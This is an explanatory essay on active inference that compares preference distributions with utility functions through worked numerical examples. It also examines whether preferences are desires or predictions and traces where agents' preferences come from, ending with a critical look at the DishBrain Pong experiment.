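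The version with fixed costs does have content. *Canonical neural networks perform active inference* uses it to argue that when a network in a certain class minimises its cost function, it also minimises variational free energy under some generative model. This is a real mathematical claim about those networks because the cost function comes first. It gives each network a prior, but doesn't establish whether a different prior would have been better. *Active Inference as a Model of Agency* (2024) calls active inference universal in a similarly qualified sense. It says that any reinforcement learning algorithm can be rewritten as active inference if it conforms to the assumptions of active inference.

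Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, point out that economists avoid this emptiness by inferring a utility function only from choices that satisfy consistency axioms. If a utility can be any log-probability, the concept can fit any behaviour. For goals, this flexibility means that the theorem adds little to the conversion formula.

### A sure thing or a gamble

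So far this form has not excluded any goal. But P* is a distribution, and the risk term in G penalises any mismatch with it, which can lead the agent to choices that no utility maximiser would make.

Suppose a lizard has P*(warm) = 0.9 and can always tell whether it is warm or cold. There is then no ambiguity, so G equals the risk. One path certainly leads to warmth. Another leads to a chute that drops the lizard somewhere warm with probability 0.9 and somewhere cold with probability 0.1. The chute matches P* exactly, so its risk is 0, while certain warmth has a risk of −ln 0.9 = 0.105. The lizard therefore slightly favours the chute, choosing it with probability 0.53. A utility maximiser with U = ln P* would choose certain warmth, because its expected utility is −0.105, compared with −0.325 for the chute.

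*The anatomy of choice* (Friston, Schwartenbeck and colleagues, 2013) gives a formula that shows where the difference comes from. Negative risk equals expected utility, with U = ln P*, plus the entropy of the outcomes. The chute loses 0.325 in expected utility and gains exactly 0.325 in entropy. Friston and colleagues call the entropy term an exploration bonus and say that it makes an agent keep its options open. It can have that effect, but the entropy is just as high when chance decides the outcome as when the lizard does, and the lizard has no options once it is in the chute.

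The paper adds that expected utility dominates when the preferences are precise. We can calculate how precise they must be in this example. With b = 1, the lizard's P* corresponds to a utility of 2.197 for warmth and 0 for cold. In the table, we keep those utilities and change the scale.

| b | P*(warm) | Risk of certain warmth | Risk of the chute | Favoured path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.750 | 0.288 | 0.072 | chute |
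| 1 | 0.900 | 0.105 | 0 | chute |
| 2 | 0.988 | 0.012 | 0.127 | certain warmth |
| 3 | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.335 | certain warmth |

The lizard switches when b reaches about 1.48, where P*(warm) is 0.963. A utility maximiser takes certain warmth in every row.

G rewards uncertainty about each day's outcome, not variety across days. Matching therefore doesn't suit an animal that likes variety, such as one that wants nine tenths of its diet to be insects and the rest leaves. Suppose the lizard plans ten days, and the same P* applies to each. Ten trips down the chute have a total risk of 0, and ten days of certain warmth have a total of 1.054. Nine warm days followed by one cold day, all planned in advance, give exactly the preferred proportions, but their total risk is 3.251, the highest of the three.

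The lizard prefers the chute to both certain warmth and certain cold, and no utility function over the outcomes can express this goal. The expected utility of a gamble always lies between the utilities of its best and worst results, so a utility maximiser never strictly prefers the gamble to both of those results. In this respect, the distributions can express more goals than utilities can.

G also depends on whether the uncertainty is in the state or in the sensation. In the second section, the sun itself felt cold one time in ten, and going there had a G of 0.325. The chute gives the lizard the same chance of feeling warm, but its G is 0. In the sun, the uncertainty is in the sensation and counts as ambiguity, which cancels the entropy bonus. In the chute, the uncertainty is in the state, so there is no ambiguity and the bonus remains. The lizard therefore ranks certain warmth below the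 chute but above the sun, although both are 90/10 gambles. Similarly, in Gottwald and Braun's example with two actions, changing how states produce observations completely changes the preference between the actions, even though the forecast of observations stays the same.

*Understanding the Origin of Information-Seeking Exploration in Probabilistic Objectives for Control* (2021) generalises the contrast. It distinguishes "evidence" objectives, which favour outcomes with a high preferred probability, from "divergence" objectives, which favour matching the whole preferred distribution. If P* is broad, a divergence objective encourages a broad range of outcomes, while an evidence objective encourages outcomes at the peak. The two coincide when P* is very sharply peaked. *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience* (2021) adds that only divergence objectives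 produce terms that reward information. On this account, the lizard favours the chute for the same mathematical reason that curiosity got an agent out of the dark room. The lizard gains 0.325 nats of information on average when it lands and sees where it is, and this gain counts in the plan's favour in G.

### Two kinds of free energy

Gottwald and Braun say some of the confusion about utilities and preferences arises because two different quantities are both called "free energy" and lead to the same exponential formula.

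They call one of them free energy from constraints. It describes an agent that wants to maximise utility but finds it costly to think. The agent starts with default choice probabilities p₀, moves to new ones p, and maximises:

expected utility − (1/b) KL[ p || p₀ ]

The KL divergence stands for the effort of deliberation. If the lizard's default is to choose among rock, wall and burrow at random, its best option at b = 1 is to choose them with probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. These numbers match the second row of the first table, but here they result from a compromise between the lizard's preference for going to the rock every time and the effort of deliberating. If deliberation takes less effort, b rises, and the lizard gets closer to always choosing the rock.

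The other quantity is variational free energy. In active inference, the agent fits its beliefs to a reference function that combines its model of the world with P*. The probabilities 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 are now the target, so even an active inference lizard with unlimited time to think and full knowledge of its state would prefer a lottery with those probabilities (risk 0) to a guaranteed place on the rock (risk 0.408). Here b is part of the goal, whereas in the first case it measures a limitation of the agent.

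*Decision, Inference, and Information* places both in one family, in which an agent minimises an expected loss plus a divergence from a prior. It also lists rate-distortion theory and soft reinforcement learning as members. The common form is useful for designing algorithms, but the example of the lizard on the rock shows that two members of the family can have different criteria for success.

Gottwald and Braun also argue that P* can be combined with the model in more than one way, and that no first principle determines which to use. The most common way is to score plans by G. Another is to multiply the model by P* directly, as if P*(o) were the probability that outcome o counts as a success. The second method gives guaranteed warmth a score of 0.9 and the chute a score of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. Higher scores are better here, so the lizard chooses guaranteed warmth, whereas under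 G it chose the chute with the same P*. A complete statement of a goal therefore has to include both P* and the rule by which the agent uses it.

### When active inference maximises reward

Matching and maximising agree when preferences are sharp, so an engineer can use sharp preferences to make an active inference agent maximise reward. Da Costa and colleagues do this by using rewards as the utilities in the conversion formula and letting b grow without limit. In this limit, and under the conditions given in the discussion of curiosity, any sequence of actions that minimises G also maximises expected reward.

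The standard scheme can still miss the best reward when it plans more than one step ahead, because it compares fixed sequences of actions. Suppose a tunnel comes out to the left or the right of a sunny rock, with equal probability, and the lizard then has to turn the correct way to reach the rock. The rock has a reward of 1, the bare ground on the wrong side has 0, and a ledge that the lizard can reach for certain has 0.6. "Take the tunnel and turn left" and "take the tunnel and turn right" each have an expected reward of 0.5, so the standard scheme with a large b goes to the ledge. But a lizard that chooses which way to turn after seeing where it has come out can always reach the rock and get 1.

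Sophisticated inference, the recursive scheme, finds this solution by working backwards. It works out the best turn from each exit, then values the tunnel by what the lizard would do next. Da Costa and colleagues prove that, as b grows without limit, the scheme becomes equivalent to backward induction, a method used since Ernst Zermelo's 1913 work on chess. In that limit, it maximises reward over any finite number of steps, but only if inference is exact, which they say the published version does not generally achieve.

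Even in the limit, the two kinds of agent differ slightly when several plans have the same expected reward. A reward maximiser has no preference among these plans, while an active inference agent prefers the ones that leave its future state most uncertain and its observations least ambiguous. Given two equally good rocks, it would rather leave to chance which one it ends up on.

Da Costa and colleagues do not treat reward maximisation as the standard for judging an agent. They cite evidence that people explore and keep their options open even when told to maximise reward. This counts against modelling people as pure reward maximisers, but many other models also include exploration.

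### Zeros, infinities and histories

The plans in these proofs stay in a sensible order if we let b grow and keep track of which plan is best. But if we first set P* to its limiting form, with probability 1 on the rock and 0 everywhere else, any plan that might miss the rock has infinite risk, so a plan that reaches it 99 times out of 100 scores no better than one that reaches it once in 100. This is why modellers who want an agent to pursue a single outcome usually leave a little probability on the others.

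A zero in P* corresponds to a utility of minus infinity, which the conversion formula never produces from finite utilities. A modeller might want one to forbid something absolutely. Suppose P*(injury) = 0. If every available plan carries some chance of injury, however small, every plan has an infinite score, and the agent cannot prefer a one-in-a-million risk to an even chance. Setting P*(injury) to one in a million lets the agent rank these two plans, which now score 0 and 6.2. But the prohibition is then no longer absolute, because a large enough advantage elsewhere can outweigh it. A goal of the form "first avoid injury, and only then consider comfort" cannot be translated exactly into a P* that can still rank risky plans, or into ordinary utilities.

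The formula can also break down when the list of outcomes is infinite. Suppose a hen wants to lay as many eggs as possible, with no upper limit, and each egg adds 1 to its utility. The sum in the denominator is then infinite for any positive b, so the formula gives no P*. No other P* can express that more eggs are always better, because the probabilities must add up to one and so must eventually fall as the number of eggs grows. Capping the number of eggs at a thousand removes the problem.

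Other goals depend on the order of events. *What is value* claims that prior beliefs can specify some movements that no value function of states can, such as walking and handwriting, which involve going round in loops. The claim is right if the state is only a position. An agent circling a ring of four cells spends a quarter of its time in each cell whichever way it goes, so distinguishing clockwise from anticlockwise requires preferences over pairs of successive cells rather than single cells. If P* gives a clockwise step from each cell a probability of 0.9 and an anticlockwise step 0.05, a clockwise step adds 0.105 to the risk and an anticlockwise step adds 2.996. But utilities can also be defined over pairs. Da Costa and colleagues note that one can always convert a reward that depends on the previous state and action into one that depends only on the current state, by including the previous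 state and action in the current state.

The same device extends to whole histories. Suppose a lizard wants to be warm on exactly one of two days. A P* over histories can give 0.49 to warm-then-cold, 0.49 to cold-then-warm and 0.01 to each of the others. A plan certain to produce one of the first two histories then has a risk of 0.713, and a plan certain to produce two warm days has a risk of 4.605. Many implementations save effort by scoring each day separately. This P* makes warmth and cold equally probable on each day alone, so every plan with a certain outcome would have a total risk of 1.386, whether or not it met the lizard's goal.

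For any finite number of steps, the conversion formula works on histories just as it does on single outcomes, but the lists become very long. Twenty days that are each either warm or cold have over a million possible histories. The goal of repaying a debt depends on history, because handing over the money counts as repayment only if there was a loan. A preference over the present moment alone can express this goal only if the modeller adds a record of the loan to the agent's state.

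## Are these preferences desires or predictions?

A goal expressed as a probability distribution has the same form as a forecast. P*(warm) = 0.9 is written the same way as a 90% chance of sun, and papers on active inference often call both "beliefs". Philosophers and neuroscientists disagree about whether an agent with this P* wants to be warm or only expects to be.

### Two directions of fit

Many philosophical theories of action follow David Hume in holding that a belief alone never moves anyone to act. Someone who believes the tap gives clean water will turn it on only if they also want water. In *Predictive Minds Can Be Humean Minds*, Junker, Bruineberg and Grünbaum attribute three claims to the Humean theory: explaining why someone acts for an end requires both a belief and a desire, desires can't be reduced to beliefs, and only desires motivate. They use "desire" broadly, for anything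 from thirst to the judgement that an action is one's duty.

Philosophers often distinguish desires from beliefs, including predictions, by their direction of fit. A belief is like a thermometer reading, which is wrong and should change if it is 15 degrees in a room at 20. A desire is like a thermostat setting. If the thermostat is set to 20 and the room is at 15, the room should change to match the setting, which isn't wrong.

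Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, replace this "should" with a claim about what benefits the agent. They argue that it is adaptive for an agent to adjust its beliefs to the world and for the world to match the agent's desires. This version is easier to study in a laboratory, but it fits badly with drug addiction, one of their own examples, because getting the drug satisfies the craving without benefiting the addict.

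Active inference seems to remove the distinction between desires and predictions. *Active inference and speech motor control* (Bradshaw, Press and Davis, 2026) gives an example. A listener who predicts the word "head" but hears "had" revises her prediction. A speaker who predicts that she will hear herself say "head" but hears "had" has the same prediction and the same error, but she keeps the prediction and adjusts her mouth until the vowel is right. In this theory, the speaker's brain predicts how her muscles will feel when she says the word, and her reflexes make the prediction true without a separate motor command. Wanting warmth can be modelled in the same way. The lizard predicts warm skin, feels cold, and moves until the prediction is correct.

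State feedback control, an older model of speech, separates the two roles. It compares a desired position of the lips and tongue with an estimate of their current position and generates a movement from the difference.

### Doing without desires

Some theorists conclude that science doesn't need desires. Van de Cruys and colleagues write that there is "no essential difference between goals or desires and beliefs or predictions". This view is known as the desert landscape because it leaves so few kinds of mental state. Part of its appeal is that one principle would then cover brains, bacteria and trees. Van de Cruys and colleagues also argue that explanations that appeal to desires tend to be circular, such as saying that people give to charity because they want to be charitable.

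That complaint is fair when a desire explains only the act that led us to attribute it. But a desire to pass an exam would lead someone to borrow notes, turn down a party and hire a tutor, so an observer who infers it from one of these acts can use it to predict the others.

Clark (2020), in *Beyond desire?*, retains desires but treats them as made up of predictions. They are webs of prior "beliefs", some of which bring about actions, and a single construct serves as both belief and desire. As Junker and colleagues explain Clark's view, wanting something means predicting what one would observe if one had already acted to get it. The strength of the desire depends on the prediction's precision, or confidence.

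Precision also determines whether an agent responds to an error by changing its prediction or by changing the world, so Van de Cruys and colleagues call direction of fit "a constant negotiation". They describe a child whose goal is to be a maths whiz but who discovers that she isn't very good at maths. When she lowers her expectations, something like a goal turns into something like a belief.

Bruineberg (2017), in *Active Inference and the Primacy of the ‘I Can’*, objects that this changes what minimising prediction error means. Someone standing under a scalding shower has excellent evidence that the water is too hot, and any experiment would confirm it. If they aimed only to find the best explanation of their sensations, they could stay there and become more certain that it is too hot. To get out, they have to treat a comfortable temperature as the expected one despite all the evidence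 against it.

### A student who expects to fail

Suppose a student has an exam tomorrow, expects to fail and wants to pass. We can first try to describe her with a single prediction about her mark. The pass mark is 50. She optimistically predicts 70, but her practice papers point to 40. If both estimates have bell-shaped uncertainty, Bayes' rule gives her an average of the two, weighted by their precision.

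| Precision of the prediction compared with the practice papers | Mark she expects |
|---|---|
| nine times as high | 67 |
| equal | 55 |
| one ninth as high | 43 |

In the top row, her expectation is well above what the practice papers suggest. This error could drive her to study, but she now expects to pass comfortably. In the bottom row, she expects to fail, but hardly any error is left to motivate her. No weighting gives her both a realistic expectation of failure and a strong push to study. Yon and colleagues argue more generally that precision is zero-sum: giving more weight to a prediction means giving less to the evidence, so a prediction that works as a desire can't also work as a belief that responds to evidence.

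A defender of the single construct can attribute several predictions to the student. Clark treats desires as predictions of various forms and timescales, so the student might predict that she will fail tomorrow and also that she would do better if she studied. But a classmate who doesn't care about the exam could predict the same things. The difference must then lie in the extra precision that the student gives to passing, and that precision functions as a desire. Junker and colleagues add that the theory has to explain how the brain sets this precision without assuming an inner agent who adjusts it at will.

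Sun and Firestone consider another defence, in which the prediction has two branches: "I will fail, or I will prevent it by studying." They reply that it is hard to say which branches such a prediction may contain, and that the defence doesn't help when the agent can't affect the outcome. For example, once the student has handed in her paper, she may still expect to fail while wanting to pass.

The planning models from the earlier sections do not have this difficulty. In this example, the student believes she will pass with probability 0.3 if she studies tonight and 0.1 if she goes to the cinema. Her results letter will be unambiguous, so G equals the risk. The table compares her with three variants.

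| Student | Chance of passing if she studies | Chance if she goes to the cinema | P*(pass) | Risk of studying | Risk of the cinema | Probability that she studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wants to pass | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 1.033 | 1.758 | 0.67 |
| Wants to pass more strongly | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.99 | 2.616 | 3.821 | 0.77 |
| Wants to fail | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.154 | 0 | 0.46 |
| Wants to pass, has just done badly on another practice paper | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.9 | 1.363 | 1.994 | 0.65 |

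The first student will probably study, but her overall chance of passing, averaged over what she might do tonight, is 0.23. She expects to fail, even though her P* gives passing a probability of 0.9. The wish is P*, and the forecast is the chance of passing under each of the two plans. The first three rows have different wishes but the same two chances of passing. In the bottom row, the forecast worsens while the wish stays the same.

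Her overall forecast does depend on her wish, because the wish affects what she will do. The student who wants to fail has an overall 0.19 chance of passing, instead of 0.23. This is why the comparison should use forecasts conditional on a plan.

### Where the models keep the wish

Junker and colleagues argue that the literature contains two theories under one name. In the "optimistic" version, an agent acts to make favourable predictions come true. In the "preference" version, which they trace to a 2015 paper by Friston and others, the agent scores plans by expected free energy. They find that only the preference version can accommodate desires.

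Their evidence is the structure of the models. A standard planning agent stores its assumptions in separate tables of numbers. Table A gives the probability of each observation in each state, table B gives the probability that an action will lead from one state to another, and table C contains the agent's preferences. For our student, 0.3 and 0.1 come from B, and 0.9 comes from C. Junker and colleagues imagine an agent that prefers seeing red but lives in a world where everything is blue. As it explores, it learns to expect blue everywhere but still prefers red. They conclude that this agent has distinct beliefs and desires.

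Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, reach a similar conclusion by separating models of movement from models of decision. Models of movement need not include desires. Decision models have no term called a desire, but they have terms that correspond to what an agent desires and how strongly. In the exam table, switching from wanting to pass to wanting to fail changes what the agent desires, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 changes how strongly the agent desires it. Smith and colleagues also simulated an agent that left a dark room for different reasons, and argue that the mathematics can make everyday psychology more precise by separating a drive for information from a drive for reward.

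This division resolves much of the disagreement. The speaker's prediction of the sound "head" doesn't have to be a desire, because her desire to say the word belongs to the earlier choice of what to do. Yon and colleagues also accept that some levels of the brain may not distinguish beliefs from desires, and object only to the claim that no level does. They doubt that a single prediction is enough even for movement. To lift an arm, the brain would have to predict that the arm was already raised and temporarily ignore the sensations showing that it wasn't, yet people can watch their own reaching movements and correct them as they make them. This objection isn't decisive, since Bradshaw and colleagues have developed an active inference account of how speakers adjust their speech when the sound of their own voice is altered.

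Friston co-wrote the 2020 letter that found no essential difference between desires and predictions. He also co-wrote Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues' *Active Inference: A Method for Phenotyping Agency in AI Systems?* (2026), which states that active inference "explicitly preserves" the classical structure of belief and desire. According to the later paper, an agent can believe it is in one state and desire an outcome it hasn't yet reached. The planning models support the 2026 paper's description.

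### Compulsions and cravings

Yon and colleagues think clinical scientists also need the distinction. People with addictions may expect no pleasure from a drug and still crave it. People with obsessive-compulsive disorder may feel a strong urge to do something they believe will have no effect.

These cases count against a theory with only one kind of state, but a separate P* doesn't fully explain them. If someone believes that checking the lock again changes nothing, then checking and not checking lead to the same outcomes and have the same risk, so a preference over outcomes gives no reason to check. A modeller could add a habit (a standing bias towards certain plans), but then the compulsion wouldn't come from a desire for any outcome.

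In *Born to act*, Krupnik (2025) argues the opposite, that the division between belief and desire is unnecessary. Krupnik describes desire as a hierarchy of inferences that starts from how the agent's feelings are changing and ends with the precision of its plans. The word "desire" is reserved for deliberate, conscious choices, where an agent can hold back from acting, so a bacterium swimming towards food has no desires. The account implies that people subjectively desire their disorders of motivation and affect, despite the suffering. This is hard to reconcile with their seeking treatment, unless Krupnik's meaning of "desire" differs somewhat from the ordinary one.

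In *Desire and Motivation in Predictive Processing*, Kiverstein, Miller and Rietveld (2024) also give feelings a role in setting precision. They start from "first priors", predictions that take priority over others. Both accounts therefore add something to prediction that has to determine which predictions an agent will act on. A Humean could call this addition a theory of how desires work.

### Is P* a prior belief?

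Many papers call P* a prior belief. In a 2022 textbook quoted by Junker and colleagues, Thomas Parr and others write that active inference "replaces the notion of value with the notion of (prior) belief". They treat a preference as the agent's belief about what it will do and encounter.

In statistics, a belief is any probability distribution over a set of states, so P* is one. Junker and colleagues point out that this technical term has no direction of fit. In the everyday sense of "belief", though, the textbook's description is false of our student. She expects a pass with probability 0.23, and the 0.9 in P* isn't an expectation of hers.

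One difference is that we can check a forecast against results. If we give each of 100 students a 0.23 chance of passing and our forecasts are well founded, about 23 should pass. If 60 do, the forecasts were too low. The same result shows nothing wrong with a P* of 0.9, because nobody was using it to estimate how many would pass. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder make the related point that predictions are true or false and desires are neither. *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, which identifies desires with predictions of reward, argues that their point rests on a mistaken idea of what desires must be like. But even if some predictions are desires, P* isn't used to predict the exam result.

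Evidence also affects predictions and preferences differently. If the student's 0.9 were a prior belief based on passing nine of ten exams, failing the next ten would lower it to 0.45, because she would have passed nine out of 20. In a standard planning model, P* stays at 0.9, although some agents are designed to learn their preferences.

Resistance to evidence doesn't by itself make something a desire. A prior based on 9,000 passes in 10,000 exams would also stay close to 0.9 after ten failures. But that prior is a belief about how often she passes, so a long enough run of failures ought to change it. P* doesn't describe how often she passes, so the failures aren't evidence against it.

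If a modeller multiplied P* into the forecast, P* would act as a prior over outcomes, but the student would become a wishful thinker, like the animal that overestimated its chance of feeling warm in the shade. In the usual planning models, the only prior that comes from P* is the one over plans, which gives studying a probability of 0.67. This is a prediction about the student's behaviour that her friends could check. It is reasonable to call the prior over plans a "prior belief", but "preference distribution" is a better name for P*.

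The word "optimism" causes similar confusion. *The Universal Optimism of the Self-Evidencing Mind* objects to using it for wishful thinking, because a person can also wish for pessimistic outcomes. The student who wants to fail has the same kind of P* as the others, and it would be odd to call her an optimist for it.

### What depends on the answer

Some of the dispute is only about labels. Whether we call table C "prior beliefs" or "desires", the risks in the exam table stay the same and the first student still studies with probability 0.67, so an engineer can use either term.

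Whether a model has one adjustable state or two affects what behavior it can explain. In *A Humean challenge to predictive coding* (2021), Klein draws on the philosopher David Lewis, who held that any values can go with any degrees of belief. According to Junker and colleagues, Klein uses this idea to argue against theories built only on predictions, which had trouble explaining why a thirsty person refuses unsafe water. In a model with two states, the person can stop wanting the water without changing a prediction about what they drink when thirsty.

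The two kinds of model also differ in what happens to a goal when it starts to look unlikely. If a single prediction serves as both the child's expectation and her goal of being a maths whiz, she loses the goal when the evidence changes the prediction. With a separate P*, she can accept that she is bad at maths and still want to be good at it. Both probably happen in real children. We could find out which has happened to a particular child by offering her a tutor who would make a real difference, since she would have a reason to accept only if she still had the goal.

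Junker and colleagues describe the choice as one between an economical theory, which has only one kind of state, and a complete theory, which explains all of motivation. They think the free energy principle leaves this choice open if it is only the claim that we can describe persisting systems as if they minimised free energy. The mechanisms inside those systems could then include desires.

Neither kind of model determines what the student must want. If her wish is a P*, it can favour passing or failing, whatever she expects. If it is a high-precision prediction, the theory still needs an explanation of why she acts to fulfil that prediction rather than her others.

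## Where do an agent's preferences come from?

The student in the last section wanted to pass because we wrote 0.9 into her P*. A real student may want to pass because she is used to passing, because her parents expect it, or because she needs the job it leads to so she can buy food. Theorists have tried to explain the content of P* by habit, other people's expectations and bodily needs, and also by a designer's choices and the fact that bodies can fail. Each proposal partly explains why an agent prefers one outcome to another, but relies on an assumption it doesn't explain.

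### Set points and evolution

Some preferences seem to come with the body. A healthy person's core temperature stays near 37 degrees and their blood glucose within a narrow range, and a modeller can write both set points into P*. In the intrinsic motivation paper discussed earlier, Kiefer treats the preference distribution as a model of such set points. Kiefer calls the distribution built in rather than learned, but adds that in simulations it works much like a reward somebody has made up.

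The weight an agent gives to a set point can also change. Grimbly et al. (2026), in *Two Routes to Interoceptive Prioritisation*, simulated agents with hunger and thirst. Some weighted their preferences uniformly, while others reweighted them during the run. Across 96 paired runs, the reweighting agents visited a smaller share of the possible signal levels (95% interval: 7 to 12 percentage points smaller), but they learned the levels they did visit at least as well. An agent's preferences therefore affect what it learns about. But here too, the researchers wrote the rule for reweighting.

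Evolution is the usual explanation for an animal's preferences, P*. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on an unlit beach is usually the sea. Hatchlings that crawled inland died, so natural selection favoured this preference. On a beach with street lamps, the same preference leads hatchlings on to the road. An inherited P* reflects what worked for an animal's ancestors and may serve the animal badly now.

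Hamidi and Deacon (2026), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, argue that the appeal to evolution only moves the question back a step. Their argument is about reinforcement learning, where an engineer supplies the reward, but it applies equally to P*. Homeostatic theories replace the engineer's reward with departures from bodily set points and attribute the set points to evolution. But natural selection can't start until there are things that survive and make varied copies of themselves, so it can't explain how such things arose. Hamidi and Deacon end the regress with a chemical system that rebuilds the conditions for its own persistence. They consider such a system necessary for agency but not enough to explain human agency, and say they haven't shown how a similar process would work in a brain.

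They are right about the order of events, but how much this matters depends on the question. Selection among turtles is enough to explain why turtles crawl towards light and not away from it. It comes too late, though, to explain why outcomes matter to anything at all, and a self-maintaining system may be a better place to look for that explanation. But lizards and woodlice both maintain themselves, so self-maintenance can't explain why one prefers warmth and the other prefers cold.

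Hamidi and Deacon also argue that a single reward is the wrong way to represent bodily needs, because a body has to stay within limits rather than maximise a quantity. An animal that has to gather food while keeping danger within a fixed limit may do best by foraging half the time. An agent that maximises one reward never has to mix its behaviour like this.

A P* doesn't express such limits easily either. Suppose an animal can tolerate a 2% chance of injury, and we write this as P*(injury) = 0.02. A plan with no chance of injury has a KL divergence from P* of 0.020, while a plan with a 4% chance has a divergence of 0.008. The animal slightly prefers the plan that breaks its limit, because that plan has the lower divergence. To avoid this, the modeller has to set P*(injury) well below the rate the animal can actually tolerate.

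### Getting used to things

An agent can also acquire preferences by counting what happens to it. It starts with a count c for each possible outcome, usually 1, and updates the counts as it goes:

new c(o) = old c(o) + α, whenever outcome o occurs

P*(o) = c(o) / (sum of all the counts)

The learning rate α determines how much each experience matters. Strictly, the counts describe a Dirichlet distribution, a probability distribution over possible P*s, and the second line gives its average.

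Suppose our lizard starts with one count each for warm and cold, and we shut it in the shaded cage, where it feels warm 20% of the time. With α = 1, its preferences change as follows.

| Sensations in the cage | P*(warm) | Probability of staying in the shade once we open the cage | Sensations in the sun before it prefers warmth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.50 | – |
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.68 | about 8 |
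| 100 | 0.206 | 0.72 | about 75 |
| 1,000 | 0.201 | 0.72 | about 750 |

The lizard had no preference at first and learned to prefer the shade only because it was confined. Earlier, we opened the cage to find out what the lizard really wanted. That test would now show only how confinement had changed it.

The last column shows how hard it is to undo a long history. *An Active Inference perspective on Neurofeedback Training* (2025) likewise notes that beliefs learned by counting become entrenched unless the model includes some forgetting. Forgetting would let the lizard recover sooner, but its preferences would then follow its most recent surroundings.

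In the 2019 paper that treats reward as an ordinary observation, Sajid and colleagues tested preference learning on a simulated frozen lake of nine squares, with a Frisbee on one square and a hole in another. An agent that fell into the hole stayed there, so it repeatedly observed itself in the hole. Agents came to prefer the hole if they met it first, or the Frisbee if they repeatedly found it. In another version, the agent also had to learn how the lake worked, which at first gave it a reason to visit every square, but after five trials it went straight to the hole.

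Sajid and colleagues call this a success, although an engineer would call it a failure. Their reason is that the agent has learned what kind of creature it is and behaves consistently. By that standard, an agent can't acquire the wrong preference as long as it sticks to the one it has.

Agents that learn their own preferences can end up in a kind of dark room. *Exploration and preference satisfaction trade-off in reward-free learning* (Sajid, Tigas and colleagues, 2021) describes agents that first learned a model of their world, then updated their preferences after each episode without any reward. On a larger frozen lake whose layout never changed, they settled into a small area. They explored most when the layout changed every 20 steps. When it changed at every step, they again acted on settled preferences and headed directly for one of two favourite places, whatever the layout. In a three-dimensional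 room with coloured floor tiles, the agents came to prefer looking at the grey walls, even though their expected free energy (G) included the information term. Those that started next to a wall didn't move.

Familiarity isn't enough to produce a preference, although people grow fond of familiar things. Someone who has had toothache every day for a year will still go to the dentist, whereas the counting rule implies that they would come to want the toothache. A modeller could stop the agent from learning to like pain by fixing that part of P* in advance, but this brings back the inherited preferences that learning was supposed to replace. The modeller also decides which outcomes the agent counts, which affects the preferences it learns. On the larger lake, most tiles were neutral, so agents that learned preferences over types of tile tended to favour neutral ones.

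Sajid and colleagues acknowledge that without a reward function, a designer loses the only clear way of telling the agent what to do. They advise against using the method where control matters, as in autonomous vehicles. If it were used there, they write, the preferences would have to be established under supervision.

### What other people expect

Other people's expectations influence much of what a person wants. In *The sense of should* (2021), Jordan Theriault, Liane Young and Lisa Feldman Barrett explain this by assuming that the brain predicts, that prediction errors use up energy, and that the brain acts in advance to avoid this energy use. If you behave as others expect, they behave more predictably towards you, which saves you energy. Theriault and colleagues propose that this is why people can feel obliged to conform, a feeling they call a sense of should, even when they have no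 reputation to gain.

A visitor to a country where people greet each other by bowing knows roughly what will happen if he bows, but not if he hugs his host. So he comes to prefer bowing, just as he would have come to prefer shaking hands in a country where people do that. The theory explains how he picks up an arbitrary custom without anyone threatening him, but not why his hosts bow in the first place, since each of them bows partly because the others expect it.

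A person can also refuse to conform and still predict how others will react. A girl who won't join in when her friends bully a classmate may know exactly how they will react. She may feel pressure to join in and also feel that she should not. The theory explains the pressure, but explaining her refusal would require someone else's expectations, perhaps her parents', or a source of "should" other than expectation. In either case, she can learn from the pressure what her friends expect, but she can't learn from it whether they are right to expect it.

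### Neurons playing Pong

In most simulations, a modeller writes P* directly. An experimenter working with living cells can't do that, but can choose the consequences of what the cells do. In *In vitro neurons learn and exhibit sentience*, Kagan, Kitchen, Friston and colleagues (2022) grew mouse and human brain cells on grids of electrodes and connected them to a simplified version of Pong, a video game in which a player moves a paddle to return a ball. They called the system DishBrain.

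The researchers signalled where the ball was relative to the paddle by choosing which of eight electrodes to pulse, and they raised the pulse rate from 4 to 40 a second as the ball came closer. Other electrodes recorded the cells' activity in two "motor" regions, and the paddle moved up or down depending on which region was more active. After a hit, all eight electrodes delivered the same regular burst for a tenth of a second. After a miss, the cells received pulses at random places and times for four seconds. Then, after a pause, the ball set off again in a random direction. Kagan and colleagues reasoned that if neurons act to minimise free energy, they should learn to avoid whatever brings unpredictable input, and so learn to hit the ball.

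They compared these cultures with three controls: electrode grids holding only nutrient liquid, cultures that moved the paddle but received no signals, and a computer simulation in which random noise moved the paddle. Over 399 sessions, only the cultures that received signals and feedback had longer rallies in the last 15 minutes than in the first five. If each session supplies one pair of measurements, the average improvement was about 0.6 times the standard deviation of the change across sessions for mouse cells (t = 6.15) and 0.9 times for human cells (t = 10.44).

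These effects are sizeable, but the evidence is weaker than the tiny p-values make it look. The 138 human-cell sessions came from only 11 cultures, and repeated sessions with one culture are not independent. The human cultures also started worse than the liquid-only grids and the random paddle, so part of their improvement was recovery from a poor start. Both kinds of culture ended with longer average rallies than every control, but the human cultures did not have significantly more rallies of over three hits than the liquid-only grids. The researchers did not randomise the experiments or blind the experimenters to the conditions, though they hid the conditions where possible before the final analysis. The cultures also seemed to start learning afresh each session.

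A second experiment, with 486 sessions, varied the feedback. Some cultures received the usual bursts, some received silence instead, and some received no feedback, with the ball bouncing on after a miss. Only the cultures that received bursts improved over time, although the silent group did better than the no-feedback group. Kagan and colleagues suggest that silence helped somewhat because the ball still restarted unpredictably.

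But besides differing in predictability, the bursts after a miss had twice the voltage of those after a hit and lasted 40 times as long. The researchers also mention a more mechanical possibility, that regular pulses may stabilise the connections between neurons and irregular ones may disrupt them. The entropy of the cells' firing, which they used as a stand-in for surprise, was higher after silence than after random pulses, even though silence produced less learning. They describe the results as supportive but not conclusive. A cleaner test would give every culture bursts of the same strength and length after a miss, regular for some and irregular for others.

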